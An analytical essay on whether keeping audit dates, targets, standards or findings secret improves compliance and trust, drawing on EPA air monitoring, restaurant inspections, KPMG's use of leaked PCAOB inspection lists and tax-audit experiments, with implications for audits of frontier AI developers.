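# How regulatory opacity affects compliance and trust in audits of frontier AI developers

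## What can be kept hidden in an audit, and from whom

Regulatory opacity is the withholding of information about oversight from the firm being overseen or from the public. Regulators, inspectors and independent auditors all withhold some information. Tax offices do not say in advance whose returns they will examine, food inspectors arrive unannounced, and bank examiners write reports that depositors never read. Regulators and scholars disagree about whether this secrecy does good or harm. The disagreement now matters for companies that build the most capable AI models, because outside audits of those companies are new and many of the rules are still undecided.

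According to one view, opaque oversight makes firms suspicious and leads them to game it. A company that cannot tell what its overseer wants, or why a decision went against it, starts to doubt that the process is fair and focuses on guessing what will be checked instead of meeting the requirement. Official advice also tends to favour openness, though it does not rely on this argument about suspicion. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit* treats guidance and checklists as ways to promote compliance, and the OECD also wants governments to publish the rules of inspection and offer appeals that firms trust.

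The opposite view is that secrecy prevents gaming, since a firm that knows what will be checked can prepare for that alone. Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, keeps both its policymaking and its enforcement confidential. Anand and Green (2012), in *Regulating Financial Institutions*, argue that this "black box" also encourages banks to cooperate and makes it harder for them to collude or lobby for favours. Their case covers only one country, however, and they assume rather than show that the regulator helped Canadian banks through the 2008 crisis. They list other likely reasons the banks came through it, including a market of five big banks and a generally conservative banking culture.

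### Developers, audits and evaluators

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) classify a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. They include companies that significantly extend an existing model as well as those that train one from scratch, but not companies that only build products on another company's model.

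In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, a third party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. This requires access to non-public information, so a review of only what the developer has published is not an audit. An evaluator is an outside organisation with a narrower job, which is to test an AI model or a developer's safeguards, whether or not a law requires the test. An evaluator might try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, while an auditor would also want to know who in the company read the result and what they did about it.

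In AI policy, "opacity" more often refers to the technology than to its oversight. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes the trouble regulators have in enforcing the law on "black box" systems, where they cannot see into the firm's product. Regulatory opacity, by contrast, means that the firm or the public cannot see into the oversight.

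### Six things an overseer can hide

| What stays hidden | Everyday example | Who does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | A lender never shows applicants the formula behind their credit scores | The firm (here, the applicant) and the public |
| The date and target of a check | Police set up a mobile speed camera without notice | Both, until the check |
| The chance of being checked | Tram passengers have no idea how often ticket inspectors ride their line | Both |
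| The content of the test | A school keeps the exam questions locked away until the morning | Both, until the test |
| The reasons for a decision | An employer turns an applicant down without saying why | Both, unless the overseer explains itself in private |
| The findings | A hygiene inspector reports to the restaurant's owner and not to the diners | Usually the public only |

Some of these rows are easy to confuse. An overseer can publish the chance of a check while hiding its date and target, just as a taxpayer may know that the tax office examines one return in a hundred without knowing whether hers is among them. An overseer can also publish the standard while hiding the test. A learner driver, for example, can study every rule of the road without knowing which route the examiner will choose.

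The right-hand column is asymmetric because an overseer can tell the firm something without telling the public, but can hardly tell the public without the firm finding out. Keeping a secret from the firm therefore means keeping it from everybody, at least until the check is over.

In banking, what is hidden from the public can differ widely from what is hidden from the bank. Tahyar (2019), a bank lawyer, told a US Senate committee that the legal framework is made in full public view but supervision operates behind closed doors. Her earlier article in Banking Perspectives, *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, points out that a US regulator can refuse to license a new bank without giving reasons, so even the applicant may not learn them. By contrast, a bank usually knows the findings of its supervisors, while its customers do not. Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*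 describes the conflict over keeping those findings confidential, between the public's need to hold banks and their regulators to account and the argument that supervision depends on informal, candid talk between bank and examiner.

The distinction also weakens the Canadian argument. Anand and Green describe the regulator as closed to both the government and the banks. Yet by their own account, the banks have early input into its guidelines, while consumers and other outsiders get only a limited chance to comment. Much of the secrecy therefore affects the public rather than the banks, and any cooperation it produces tells us little about how a firm behaves when the regulator withholds information from the firm itself.

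Proposals for AI audits also keep different things from different audiences. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply criteria fixed in advance, and want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's test material without the auditor's consent. The company's board would receive the full report, and outsiders would receive a summary. In biosecurity, publishing the test questions may itself be dangerous, which is a reason to hide them from the public regardless of any worry about the developer. At present, developers mostly grant access under negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

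### Compliance, gaming and the speed limit

Compliance means meeting the purpose of a requirement whether or not anyone is checking. Gaming means improving the measured result without equally improving what it is supposed to measure.

Guynn (2019), in *A Case for Full Model, Scenario and Results Transparency*, doubts that gaming and compliance differ much in practice. Guynn, who headed the financial institutions group at the law firm Davis Polk, was criticizing the Federal Reserve's reasons for keeping parts of its bank stress tests secret. These tests estimate how large banks would fare in a severe downturn. He called "gaming" a loaded word and asked whether drivers who average 74.9, or even 79.9, under a posted speed limit of 75 are gaming the limit or complying with it.

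Under the definitions above, a driver who holds 74.9 along the whole road complies, even if she does it only to avoid a fine and has picked the highest speed the law allows. The limit is about speed, and she keeps within it. The driver at 79.9 breaks the limit and bets that the police will let it go, which is ordinary non-compliance. The gamer, who does not appear in Guynn's example, brakes for the camera and speeds up after it.

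Drivers who slow down only near speed cameras are common enough to affect average speeds. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways*, compared speeds before and after cameras were installed on two Flemish motorways with a limit of 120 km/h. They measured speeds at five points on each road, from 3 km before the camera to 3.8 km after it, and used other locations to correct for general trends. At the camera, average speed fell by 6.4 km/h and the odds of a driver exceeding the limit fell by 80%. Speeds before and after the camera hardly fell. The study covered only two sites, but the pattern appeared at both, and someone who measured speeds only at the cameras would have overestimated their effect on the road as a whole.

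Guynn is right that critics can use "gaming" to smear firms that simply aim at the published target. But his analogy works because a speed camera measures exactly what the limit governs, and most audits don't measure their subject so directly. A bank's stress-test result is a proxy for its ability to survive a crisis, and an AI model's test score is a proxy for how it will behave in use, so either result can improve without any improvement in what it represents. Guynn finds this narrower worry "more persuasive" than the general complaint, but he would have the regulator prohibit specific kinds of manipulation and punish banks that practise them, rather than rely on secrecy.

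Penalties need detection, and the proposal looks thinner there. De Pauw and colleagues could see the V only because they also measured speeds where drivers had no reason to slow down. In VRT NWS's *Police outsmarted thousands of motorists dodging speed cameras*, a Belgian federal police spokesman describes responding to the same behaviour by putting more cameras, fixed and mobile, along a longer stretch of road, including before and after the old ones. This relies partly on secrecy, because drivers cannot be sure where the mobile cameras stand, and partly on coverage, which would work even if drivers had a map. So an overseer who wants less gaming can check more of what it oversees instead of hiding the check, though this costs more.

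### Trust that follows the facts

A definition of trust must allow for misplaced trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines a person as trusting an AI model when she believes it can do some specified thing she relies on it for, and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the model's actual trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one can test this by changing how trustworthy the model is and seeing whether her trust changes too.

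The definition also applies fairly well to companies and overseers. Diners who rely on a hygiene grade in a restaurant window have warranted trust if a filthy kitchen would lose the grade. If the inspector gives every kitchen top marks, their trust is unwarranted, even though they may feel just as safe. A survey of how much people trust an audit therefore cannot show whether the audit is good.

Distrust can also be warranted. A firm that suspects its overseer of acting arbitrarily may be right, and in that case more explanation would not, and perhaps should not, remove the suspicion. This complicates the claim that opacity causes suspicion, since secretive overseers may also be worse at overseeing, and firms may distrust them for that reason.

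### Two causal chains

The two views at the start assume different sequences of events. In the first, opacity makes the firm suspicious, so it cooperates less and, in the stronger version of this view, goes on to game the audit. In the second, the firm learns from disclosure what the check contains, predicts its score, and games the check by adjusting that score.

In a 2019 notice in the Federal Register, the Federal Reserve defended both publishing banks' stress test results and withholding full details of its models. Before its first stress test in 2009, many analysts had warned that publishing loss estimates for individual banks would be destabilising. The Federal Reserve reported that publication had instead won public and market confidence. But it declined to release its models in full, because banks might then alter their results "without actually changing the risks they face". It also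 turned down requests to give banks extra detail in private, since its practice was to share only what it published about the test.

These points are compatible because publishing the findings built confidence, while disclosing the content of the test risked gaming. Schools make the same distinction when they publish the syllabus, keep the exam questions secret and return the marked papers. Even Guynn, who wants nearly everything disclosed, would keep the stress test's sudden market shock secret until the date on which the test captures banks' positions, because the shock is supposed to be unexpected.

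The Federal Reserve was judging its own programme, and the confidence it described was that of the public and the markets. The notice offers no evidence on whether banks felt less suspicious or cooperated more. The dispute has continued, with both sides saying they are protecting trust. On 30 September, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised further changes to make the test more transparent and accountable. The vote was 6 to 1, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Governor Michael Barr objected that the result would be a test without credibility, the Brazilian outlet TNOnline reported in *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

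People can try to learn and game a rule even when it is hidden, which weakens the argument that disclosure leads to gaming. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for undisclosed decision rules such as credit scores. It defines the "price of opacity" as the prediction error of a hidden rule minus that of a published one, where both are designed to withstand manipulation. Under a condition derived in the paper, this difference is strictly positive, so the decision-maker predicts more accurately by publishing the rule.

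*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) reaches a similar result for rules that change over time. People in its model cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, with weights that depend on a parameter γ. Hiding the rule can then multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), a factor of ten when γ is 0.9. These are mathematical models of individuals facing a classifier, and the bound does not predict how many mistakes a decision-maker would make in practice. The models do show that secrecy does not necessarily prevent gaming.

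Disclosing what a test covers can also do good even when people study only that material. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) uses speeding drivers as a model for school exams and finds that the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. He concludes that schools should announce exactly what the test requires when pupils find learning hard. He reasons that these pupils need concentrated incentives, and that they at least learn the tested material.

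The middle step in the chain from opacity to suspicion is the doubtful one. A firm that does not know what its overseer wants might resent this and cooperate less, or it might take extra care. Opacity alone does not determine which response follows, and the response could well differ between a firm that cannot learn the date of an inspection and one that cannot learn why it failed one.

Hiding the test while explaining the decision is often a good compromise, but the explanation can reveal part of the test. An examiner who tells a learner driver exactly which junction she got wrong also tells her part of the route. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to be able to correct factual errors in an auditor's draft findings, and they want the auditor's test material kept from those companies. But an auditor who shows a developer enough of a failed test to let it contest the result may not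 be able to use that test again.

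## Keeping inspection dates and targets secret

A firm that cares only about money complies on a given day if the penalty it expects for not complying is larger than the cost of complying. In symbols, the condition is

p × F > c

where p is the chance that the overseer checks that day and catches the violation, F is the penalty, and c is the cost of a day's compliance. A firm that learns the date of an inspection learns what p is on each day.

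Suppose a factory spends 1,000 a day to run its filters and pays a penalty of 20,000 if an inspector finds them off. The inspector comes one day in six. If the factory doesn't know which day, leaving the filters off carries an expected penalty of 20,000 ÷ 6, or about 3,333, each day, so it runs them daily. If it knows the day, it risks the penalty only on that day, so it runs the filters then and saves 5,000 over the other five. In both cases the inspector finds the filters running on every visit, so she can't tell from her records whether the factory knows when she is coming.

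Secrecy also reduces the number of inspections needed. With these numbers, any daily chance of inspection above one in twenty is enough to keep the filters on, whereas an inspector who announced her dates would have to come every day to get the same result.

Inspection dates have to be unpredictable, which is harder than leaving them unannounced. If the inspector visits exactly once in every six-day cycle and comes on day two, the factory can switch off its filters for the remaining four days. On average, it would run them for 3.5 days in six. To prevent this, the inspector would have to draw lots each morning, so that a visit yesterday does not make a visit today any less likely.

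With weak penalties, the result reverses. If the fine is only 5,000, a secret check one day in six produces an expected penalty of 833, which is less than the cost of complying, so the factory never runs its filters. If it knows the date, it at least runs them on that day. Lazear uses similar reasoning about concentrated incentives to advise telling struggling pupils what the exam will cover. *Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (Dechenaux and Andrew, 2019) also finds that surprise inspections are not always better. In its model, a few competing firms choose whether to comply and whether to avoid detection, and the better regime depends on the number of firms, demand and the cost of compliance.

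The worked example assumes that the factory knows the chance of a check, and firms that have to guess it may behave differently. It also assumes that the factory can start or stop complying overnight. A factory that had to rebuild its chimney to comply would gain little from knowing the date. Firms should therefore game inspection dates most when they can comply quickly and then stop, and studies of air pollution and restaurant kitchens broadly support this.

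### Air monitors on a public calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for fine particles in the air and uses monitoring sites to judge whether each county meets them. Many sites collect the particles on filters, which a technician has to fetch and a laboratory analyse. To save money, the EPA lets many sites sample only one day in six, and for years it posted the coming year's sampling dates on its website.

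Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested whether the air was dirtier on the five days of each six-day cycle when the monitors were off. Since the monitors had no readings for those days, he used NASA satellite data, which estimate the particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. The satellite data had one reading a day for each 10 km by 10 km square, and the study covered 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Hardly anything else that affects pollution follows a six-day cycle, so a regular difference between sampling days and other days is probably due to the monitoring schedule.

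Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It dropped only on the day the monitor ran, and the unmonitored days did not differ significantly from each other. Zou found no such gap around sites that sample every day. He also found none around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, most of which follow the six-day calendar but have no legal limit to enforce. This second comparison makes it unlikely that the sampling dates were cleaner for some unrelated reason.

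He then looked at 490 monitoring sites that closed. The gap around them was 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed. The national calendar continued, so he could still identify the days on which they would have sampled. Pollution rose on those days and changed little on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days rather than simply moving their pollution to unmonitored ones, so the calendar probably did not make the unmonitored days dirtier. The harm is that the official readings were too low, which can spare a county the stricter rules for breaking the limit.

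The gap also varied widely around this average. It exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was undetectable when the level had been far below it. The deterrence condition predicts this, since a county far below the limit has no penalty to avoid.

It is less clear who does the gaming. The EPA judges counties, so one factory among many gains little by cutting back alone, and factories do not usually have last month's readings. Local governments do have them, and they could lose highway funding if the area stays above the limit. They also issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that a city was 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Since only one day in six is monitored, this comes to about 100 extra warnings over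 ten years. He takes this as a sign that local governments may also coordinate with industry, though he did not observe this directly.

Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which used only about 60% of their capacity and so could shift production between days. Power plants, by contrast, often run around the clock, and slowing down one day in six would be very costly for them.

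Zou doubts that a random schedule would work well here, because filter sampling takes a lot of fieldwork and the people who run the monitors need to know the dates in advance. Those people work for the state and local governments that want to stay under the limit. More frequent sampling looks more promising. At sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou did find a response at those far from any daily monitor. In the worked example, a firm that knew the dates would still switch off its filters on two days in three, but real polluters may find it too much trouble to rearrange their work that often.

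### The EPA withdraws its calendar

The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded in *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) that the public monitoring calendar gives polluters an opportunity to hide their peak emissions. It analysed 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020 and found that when monitors were off, pollution was about 9% higher near sites that monitor one day in three and about 4% higher near sites that monitor daily. Its analysis of sites that monitor one day in six was inconclusive.

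These numbers are larger than Zou's but much weaker evidence. They also don't fit his results very well, since he found a gap at sites monitored every sixth day and almost none at sites monitored every third day. The numbers for daily sites are odd too, because those sites have no scheduled days off for a polluter to exploit. The EPA Office of Inspector General suggests that local agencies might schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air, but it found no improper use of the codes that agencies enter to explain missing readings.

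The inspectors' method may explain some of the difference. They compared average pollution on days when monitors were on and off without controlling for other factors, and they included wildfires and other exceptional events, which the EPA excludes when it judges compliance. They acknowledge that these choices may make their estimates inaccurate. Their pollution data also came from a model that uses monitor readings as one of its inputs, so the data depended partly on whether the monitors were running.

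A second analysis compared the air at each site when its monitor was on and when it was off. Of the 423 sites that did not sample daily, 151 (36%) had significantly worse air when the monitor was off, and 17 had significantly worse air when it was on. Of all the sites with worse air when the monitor was off, including those that sampled daily, 31 would have gone from meeting the particle limit to breaking it if the inspectors had counted the gap. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the report's claims, but it did not share those analyses with the inspectors.

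The EPA accepted the recommendations anyway. In December 2024, after the inspectors raised the issue during their fieldwork, the agency agreed to stop posting the calendar and to share it only with monitoring agencies and others who need it. This may not achieve much, because local governments, which Zou suspects of coordinating the response, still have the dates. And if sampling still follows a strict cycle, anyone who learns one date can work out the later ones.

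Polluters may not need to know the monitoring schedule in advance if they can see the readings as they come in. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received monitor readings from the state every five minutes and allegedly used them to adjust its emissions when a nearby monitor was detecting them. Oklahoma had given the same company similar access at another plant and withdrew it after a complaint.

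Monitoring every day would avoid the problem, and it has become cheaper. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, a continuous automatic monitor cost an average of $22,456 a year in January 2025, compared with $41,151 for a filter-based one. The share of sites that sample only on some days fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023. The EPA also promised a screening tool that would compare monitor readings with other pollution data, roughly as Zou did with satellites. An auditor could make a similar comparison using an AI developer's internal logs.

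### Restaurants that know the inspector is in the building

Unlike air monitoring, which covers whole counties, restaurant inspections can show what a single firm does when it expects a check, because some kitchens get a warning by accident. In a hotel, casino or food court, several kitchens share one building, and an inspector often visits more than one of them on the same day. The visit surprises staff at the first kitchen, but staff at the others have probably heard about it by the time she arrives.

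*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) studied kitchens in Los Angeles County that could be warned of an inspection when inspectors visited another kitchen in the same building first. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, when a kitchen was the only one in its building inspected that day than when others were inspected too. These figures probably understate the effect of a warning, because the records gave the date of each inspection but not the time, so the comparison group included kitchens that were inspected first and had no warning.

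Las Vegas records when each restaurant inspection starts, which shows the order of inspections. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, studied 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. Because restaurants that tend to come first might be dirtier anyway, the study compared each restaurant's results on days when it came first with its results on days when it came later. Restaurants received 21% more demerits, or penalty points, when they came first than when they came later and had some warning. They also received 31% more citations for critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning.

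The difference was concentrated in violations that staff can fix quickly. A cook who hears that an inspector is next door can throw out old food but can't replace the plumbing. Makofske also tested whether inspectors got tired during a visit or chose to start with the worst kitchens, and neither seemed to explain the result.

The effect is real but modest in absolute terms. The restaurants averaged 5.7 demerits when they had some warning, and being inspected first added about 1.2 for the same restaurant. A restaurant can normally have up to 10 demerits and still get an A. The worked example, where compliance collapses on unchecked days, exaggerates what happens in most kitchens. Restaurants have other reasons to keep clean, including not making their customers ill, and a few minutes' warning is much less useful than knowing the inspection dates in advance.

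Inspectors may detect fewer violations when the people they inspect know when to expect them. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call, at times arranged in advance. Most other food businesses still had ordinary visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) found that the number of violations detected fell by 41% in the video inspections. Some of this drop may be because a camera misses things, but detection also fell by 53% for five violations that inspectors detect with tests in both formats.

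When inspectors returned in person, they found 28% more violations than before the video calls. If scheduling the calls had only given kitchens time to tidy up, the number should have returned to its earlier level. The rise suggests that standards had slipped because kitchens no longer feared a surprise inspection. Announcing the date may therefore have worsened hygiene as well as hidden violations, though hospital kitchens were operating under unusual conditions during the pandemic.

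Predictable inspections can also mislead an overseer about where to look next. Many agencies, including the one in Las Vegas, respond to poor results with further inspections or harsher penalties. Makofske points out that if some firms can predict inspections, this policy may target the firms that are worst at predicting them rather than the worst offenders. He suggests sending a team to large buildings to inspect several kitchens at once, which would keep the surprise without requiring more inspectors overall.

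### How KPMG obtained its inspectors' list

An overseer can also hide which part of a firm's work it will examine. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of the accounting firms that audit public companies. It examines only some of each firm's audits, and keeps its selection and selection method secret until it notifies the firm. KPMG, one of the largest of these firms, obtained the list of its audits selected for inspection, according to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC. KPMG admitted the facts in the order.

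KPMG had a strong motive to find out which of its audits would be inspected. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined (46%), up from 34% the year before. KPMG made better results a priority, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of the firm. He brought confidential files with him, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Within days, his new superiors asked him for the list.

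The 2015 list was of limited use to KPMG because the firm had already locked the files for all but two of the listed audits. It could still coach its staff for the inspectors' questions. It also passed the new recruit's knowledge of the PCAOB's selection method to a consultant it had hired to predict the next year's targets.

KPMG got the next list in March 2016, when a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion telephoned a former colleague, by then also at KPMG, and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on these companies, but this time it could still change the audit papers, because the rules allowed 45 days after each report to assemble the final file. Senior staff arranged a new review of the papers for seven banks on the list and suggested changes. To hide the reason, one of them told the audit teams that the firm was gathering information on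 all 35 banks in an existing quality programme.

KPMG's inspection results improved considerably. Inspectors had often criticised how the firm checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, but in 2016 they had no comments on this. They singled out two of the reworked audits as good examples to learn from. One KPMG partner worried that if the firm failed to get the next year's list, the deficiencies would return and be difficult to explain.

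In early 2017, the same PCAOB employee passed on another list, this time of 47 audits. A senior partner called it "too good not to use". But a KPMG partner who was warned about an inspection of her audit suspected where the warning had come from. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB before anyone had changed the relevant papers.

The PCAOB then inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks to replace the 2016 inspections that KPMG had known about. Six of those audits had deficiencies in an area where the earlier inspections had found none. The comparison is rough because the banks were different, but it is about as close as a real case comes to testing the same firm with and without warning. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread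 cheating on internal training exams.

Investors had already received the audit reports, so tidying the files afterwards could improve the inspection results without improving the audits those investors had relied on. The PCAOB keeps its targets secret to prevent this kind of gaming.

The KPMG case also shows a drawback of secrecy. If the PCAOB had published its list of audits to inspect, every firm would have prepared for it, the inspections would have revealed less, and nobody would have had a reason to steal it. Because the list was secret, it was valuable to KPMG, and anyone at the PCAOB with access to it had something to offer a future employer. An undetected leak can also be worse than an announced inspection, because an inspector who has announced her visit knows to discount what she finds. The PCAOB believed it had surprised KPMG, so it took the reworked files as evidence of good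 auditing.

Overseers can reduce this risk by choosing targets as late as possible, since a choice can't leak before it is made. They can also shorten the time in which a leak is useful. KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing an audit report, so it could no longer quietly rework them if it received a leaked list of inspection targets a month later.

### Surprise inspections and trust

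None of these studies measured whether firms trusted their inspectors. Zou and the EPA's inspectors measured particles in the air, and Makofske counted violations. The SEC's order describes KPMG as anxious about its results, but does not record whether KPMG thought the PCAOB treated it fairly. The evidence supports the claim that disclosing dates and targets leads to gaming, but does not show whether hiding them makes firms suspicious.

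Keeping inspection dates secret may do little damage to trust if the standards are public. Las Vegas restaurants do not know when the inspector will come, but they can find out what counts as a violation, how many demerits it carries and what grade the total will earn. But a firm might take unannounced visits as a sign that the overseer expects it to cheat, and become less willing to volunteer its problems. Maricopa County's return from appointments to surprise visits would have been a good opportunity to find out whether surprise visits reduce trust, by asking the same kitchens about their inspectors before and after the change.

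## Leaving firms unsure how likely an audit is

The factory with the filters knew that an inspector came one day in six, but not which day. Many overseers also hide how likely an inspection is. Economists speak of risk when people know the probability of an event, and of ambiguity when they don't. A player who knows that a bag holds 95 white balls and 5 red ones runs a 5% risk of drawing red. If she doesn't know how many balls are red, she faces ambiguity.

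Tax authorities have long relied on taxpayers not knowing how likely an audit is. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks some tax returns at random and others by a secret formula. It has testified that both the randomness and the secrecy help to make people pay, according to *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare* (Snow and Warren, 2005). The IRS cannot afford to audit everyone, and in the 2002 fiscal year it examined fewer than 0.6% of individual returns.

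The IRS keeps only some of its audit information secret. In 1972, Susan Long and her husband began a series of lawsuits over the agency's audit data, and their first success established that the IRS could not withhold its audit rates for different income groups. By 2011, according to *Can Transparency Hurt?* (Tan and Yim, 2011), the agency published those rates but withheld the details that make one return more likely to be audited than another. A taxpayer could therefore look up the average rate for people with her income, but not her own chance of being audited.

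### When secrecy lowers compliance

In the simplest economic model, ambiguity about the audit rate doesn't affect behavior. Someone who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, and who cares only about the average, behaves as she would if she knew it was 5%.

Snow and Warren argue that real taxpayers differ in their attitude to ambiguity. In their model, taxpayers' beliefs about the audit rate are right on average, but their attitude to ambiguity distorts how they act on those beliefs. Hiding the rate reduces evasion by ambiguity-averse taxpayers, who act as though an audit were more likely than it is, and increases evasion by ambiguity-loving taxpayers, who act as though it were less likely.

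Secrecy can make an audit seem more or less likely than it is. Suppose, in a simplified example, that the true audit rate is 5%, but a taxpayer knows only that it lies between 0% and 20% and acts on a weighted average of those two figures. If she gives 20% half the weight, she acts on 0.5 × 20% = 10%, double the true rate. If she gives it a fifth of the weight, she acts on 0.2 × 20% = 4%, which is below the true rate.

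The size of the penalty determines which of these two people secrecy affects. Suppose evasion saves 1,000 and costs 15,000 if an audit reveals it. At a published audit rate of 5%, the expected penalty is 750, so both people evade. If the rate is secret, the cautious person estimates it at 10%, expects a penalty of 1,500, and complies. If the penalty is 22,000, the expected penalty at the published rate is 1,100, so both comply. Secrecy can then only do harm, because the optimist estimates the rate at 4%, expects a penalty of 880, and evades. Hiding the rate therefore makes most sense for an overseer whose real rate is too low to deter anyone.

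According to Snow and Warren, someone the IRS caught evading tax had to pay a total of between 1.2 and 1.75 times the unpaid tax. The audit rate was below 0.6%, so a taxpayer who hid income that only an audit would reveal could expect to lose about one cent for every dollar of tax evaded.

Snow and Warren cite two experiments in which participants faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss. About three-quarters were ambiguity-averse in one and nearly two-thirds in the other, while only 5% and 9% were ambiguity-loving. The rest were neutral, and secrecy has no effect on them. However, Snow and Warren also cite studies that estimate the behaviour of a single typical person, and these suggest a liking for ambiguity when a loss is unlikely.

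They conclude that this variety weakens the case for secrecy, since a tax authority cannot tell taxpayers who like ambiguity from those who dislike it. That caution seems right, but the experiments on individuals still favour secrecy on balance. Secrecy would lower total compliance only if the small minority who like ambiguity responded much more strongly than the majority. A later theoretical paper, *Optimism, Pessimism, Audit Uncertainty, and Tax Compliance* (2017), finds that expected tax revenue tends to rise with uncertainty about audits, though the effect depends on how optimistic taxpayers are and what else they learn about the audit rate.

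### Laboratory experiments

In a typical tax experiment, participants receive income, decide how much to declare, and pay a fine if an audit catches them cheating. *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* (Alm, Jackson and McKee, 1992) was among the first studies to examine uncertain audit rates this way. According to Snow and Warren, related work by the same three economists suggests that uncertainty raises compliance when taxpayers believe their evasion has no effect on government spending. This condition significantly limits the finding, because people often care what their taxes pay for.

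Secrecy can also make additional audits less effective as a deterrent. In a 1982 experiment by Spicer and Thomas, which Snow and Warren also describe, evasion was less closely related to the audit rate when participants had less precise information about it. An overseer that doubles its inspections without telling firms may therefore deter few additional violations, at least until firms notice.

Telling people whether they will be audited seems to be worse for compliance than leaving them unsure. In *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm and McKee told some participants that they would face an audit, which let the others work out that they would not. Compliance rose among those expecting an audit but fell enough among the rest to lower it overall. This result concerns disclosing who will be audited, though, and an overseer can publish its audit rate without naming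 anyone.

In *Can Strategic Uncertainty Help Deter Tax Evasion?*, Tan and Yim (2011) tested a rule that makes the audit rate depend on what other taxpayers do. They recruited 192 students at Tilburg University, who played 30 rounds in groups of eight. In each round, a student received either €25 or €10 and reported a high or a low income. The tax was €12.50 on a high income and €2.50 on a low one. A student who received €25 and reported a low income saved €10, but if she was audited, she had to repay the €10 and pay a €10 fine.

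Some students knew that every low-income report had a 40% chance of an audit. Others knew only that the computer would audit at most two low-income reports in their group of eight. If two people reported a low income, both were audited, but if all eight did, each had a one-in-four chance. Students under this "bounded" rule had to guess how many others would cheat.

When students had a 50% chance of receiving the high income, those who received it cheated 60.8% of the time under the fixed rate and 57.1% under the bounded rule, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Tan and Yim raised the chance to 90% and kept the limit of two audits, cheating fell to 34.0%. They attribute the fall to greater uncertainty about what the other students would do.

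Students may simply have noticed that cheating no longer paid on average. With so many high incomes, a cheat had few honest low-income reports to hide among. On average, about 3.2 of the eight students reported a low income, so two audits covered roughly 60% of those reports. Cheating pays on average only when the chance of an audit is below 50%.

In *Can Transparency Hurt?*, Tan and Yim present the same comparison as a test of disclosure. The fixed rate represents publishing only the average audit probability, and the bounded rule represents publishing how that probability is determined. Honest reporting was 39% under the fixed rate and 43% under the bounded rule, and it reached 66% when high incomes were more common. They conclude that disclosing the details does not necessarily reduce compliance. These percentages equal 100% minus the cheating rates above, so the two papers appear to describe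 one experiment and should count as one piece of evidence.

The conclusion is reasonable but narrow. Students with the fixed rate knew their exact chance of an audit, but taxpayers don't when an authority hides its selection rule. The experiment shows that explaining a particular rule did no harm, but not what happens when an overseer explains nothing.

Student experiments may also exaggerate the effect of ambiguity. Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014) ran a tax experiment with 200 students, 200 employees whose tax goes through a third party, and 120 self-employed people who file their own returns. In one condition, participants did not know the audit probability. The students complied least and responded most to changes in the rules, particularly to ambiguity about audits.

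### Letters to 20,440 firms

The best evidence on real firms comes from Uruguay. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2021), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with the tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, then measured how much value added tax (VAT) each firm paid. The VAT records were on paper, so the authority relied heavily on audits to find evasion.

Every firm in the main group received a letter. Some letters contained only general tax information. Others also included the probability that the authority would audit this year's return within the next three years, and the usual penalty. To vary these numbers without lying, Bergolo and colleagues calculated them from random samples of 50 similar firms. The stated probabilities ranged from 2% to 25% and averaged 11.7%.

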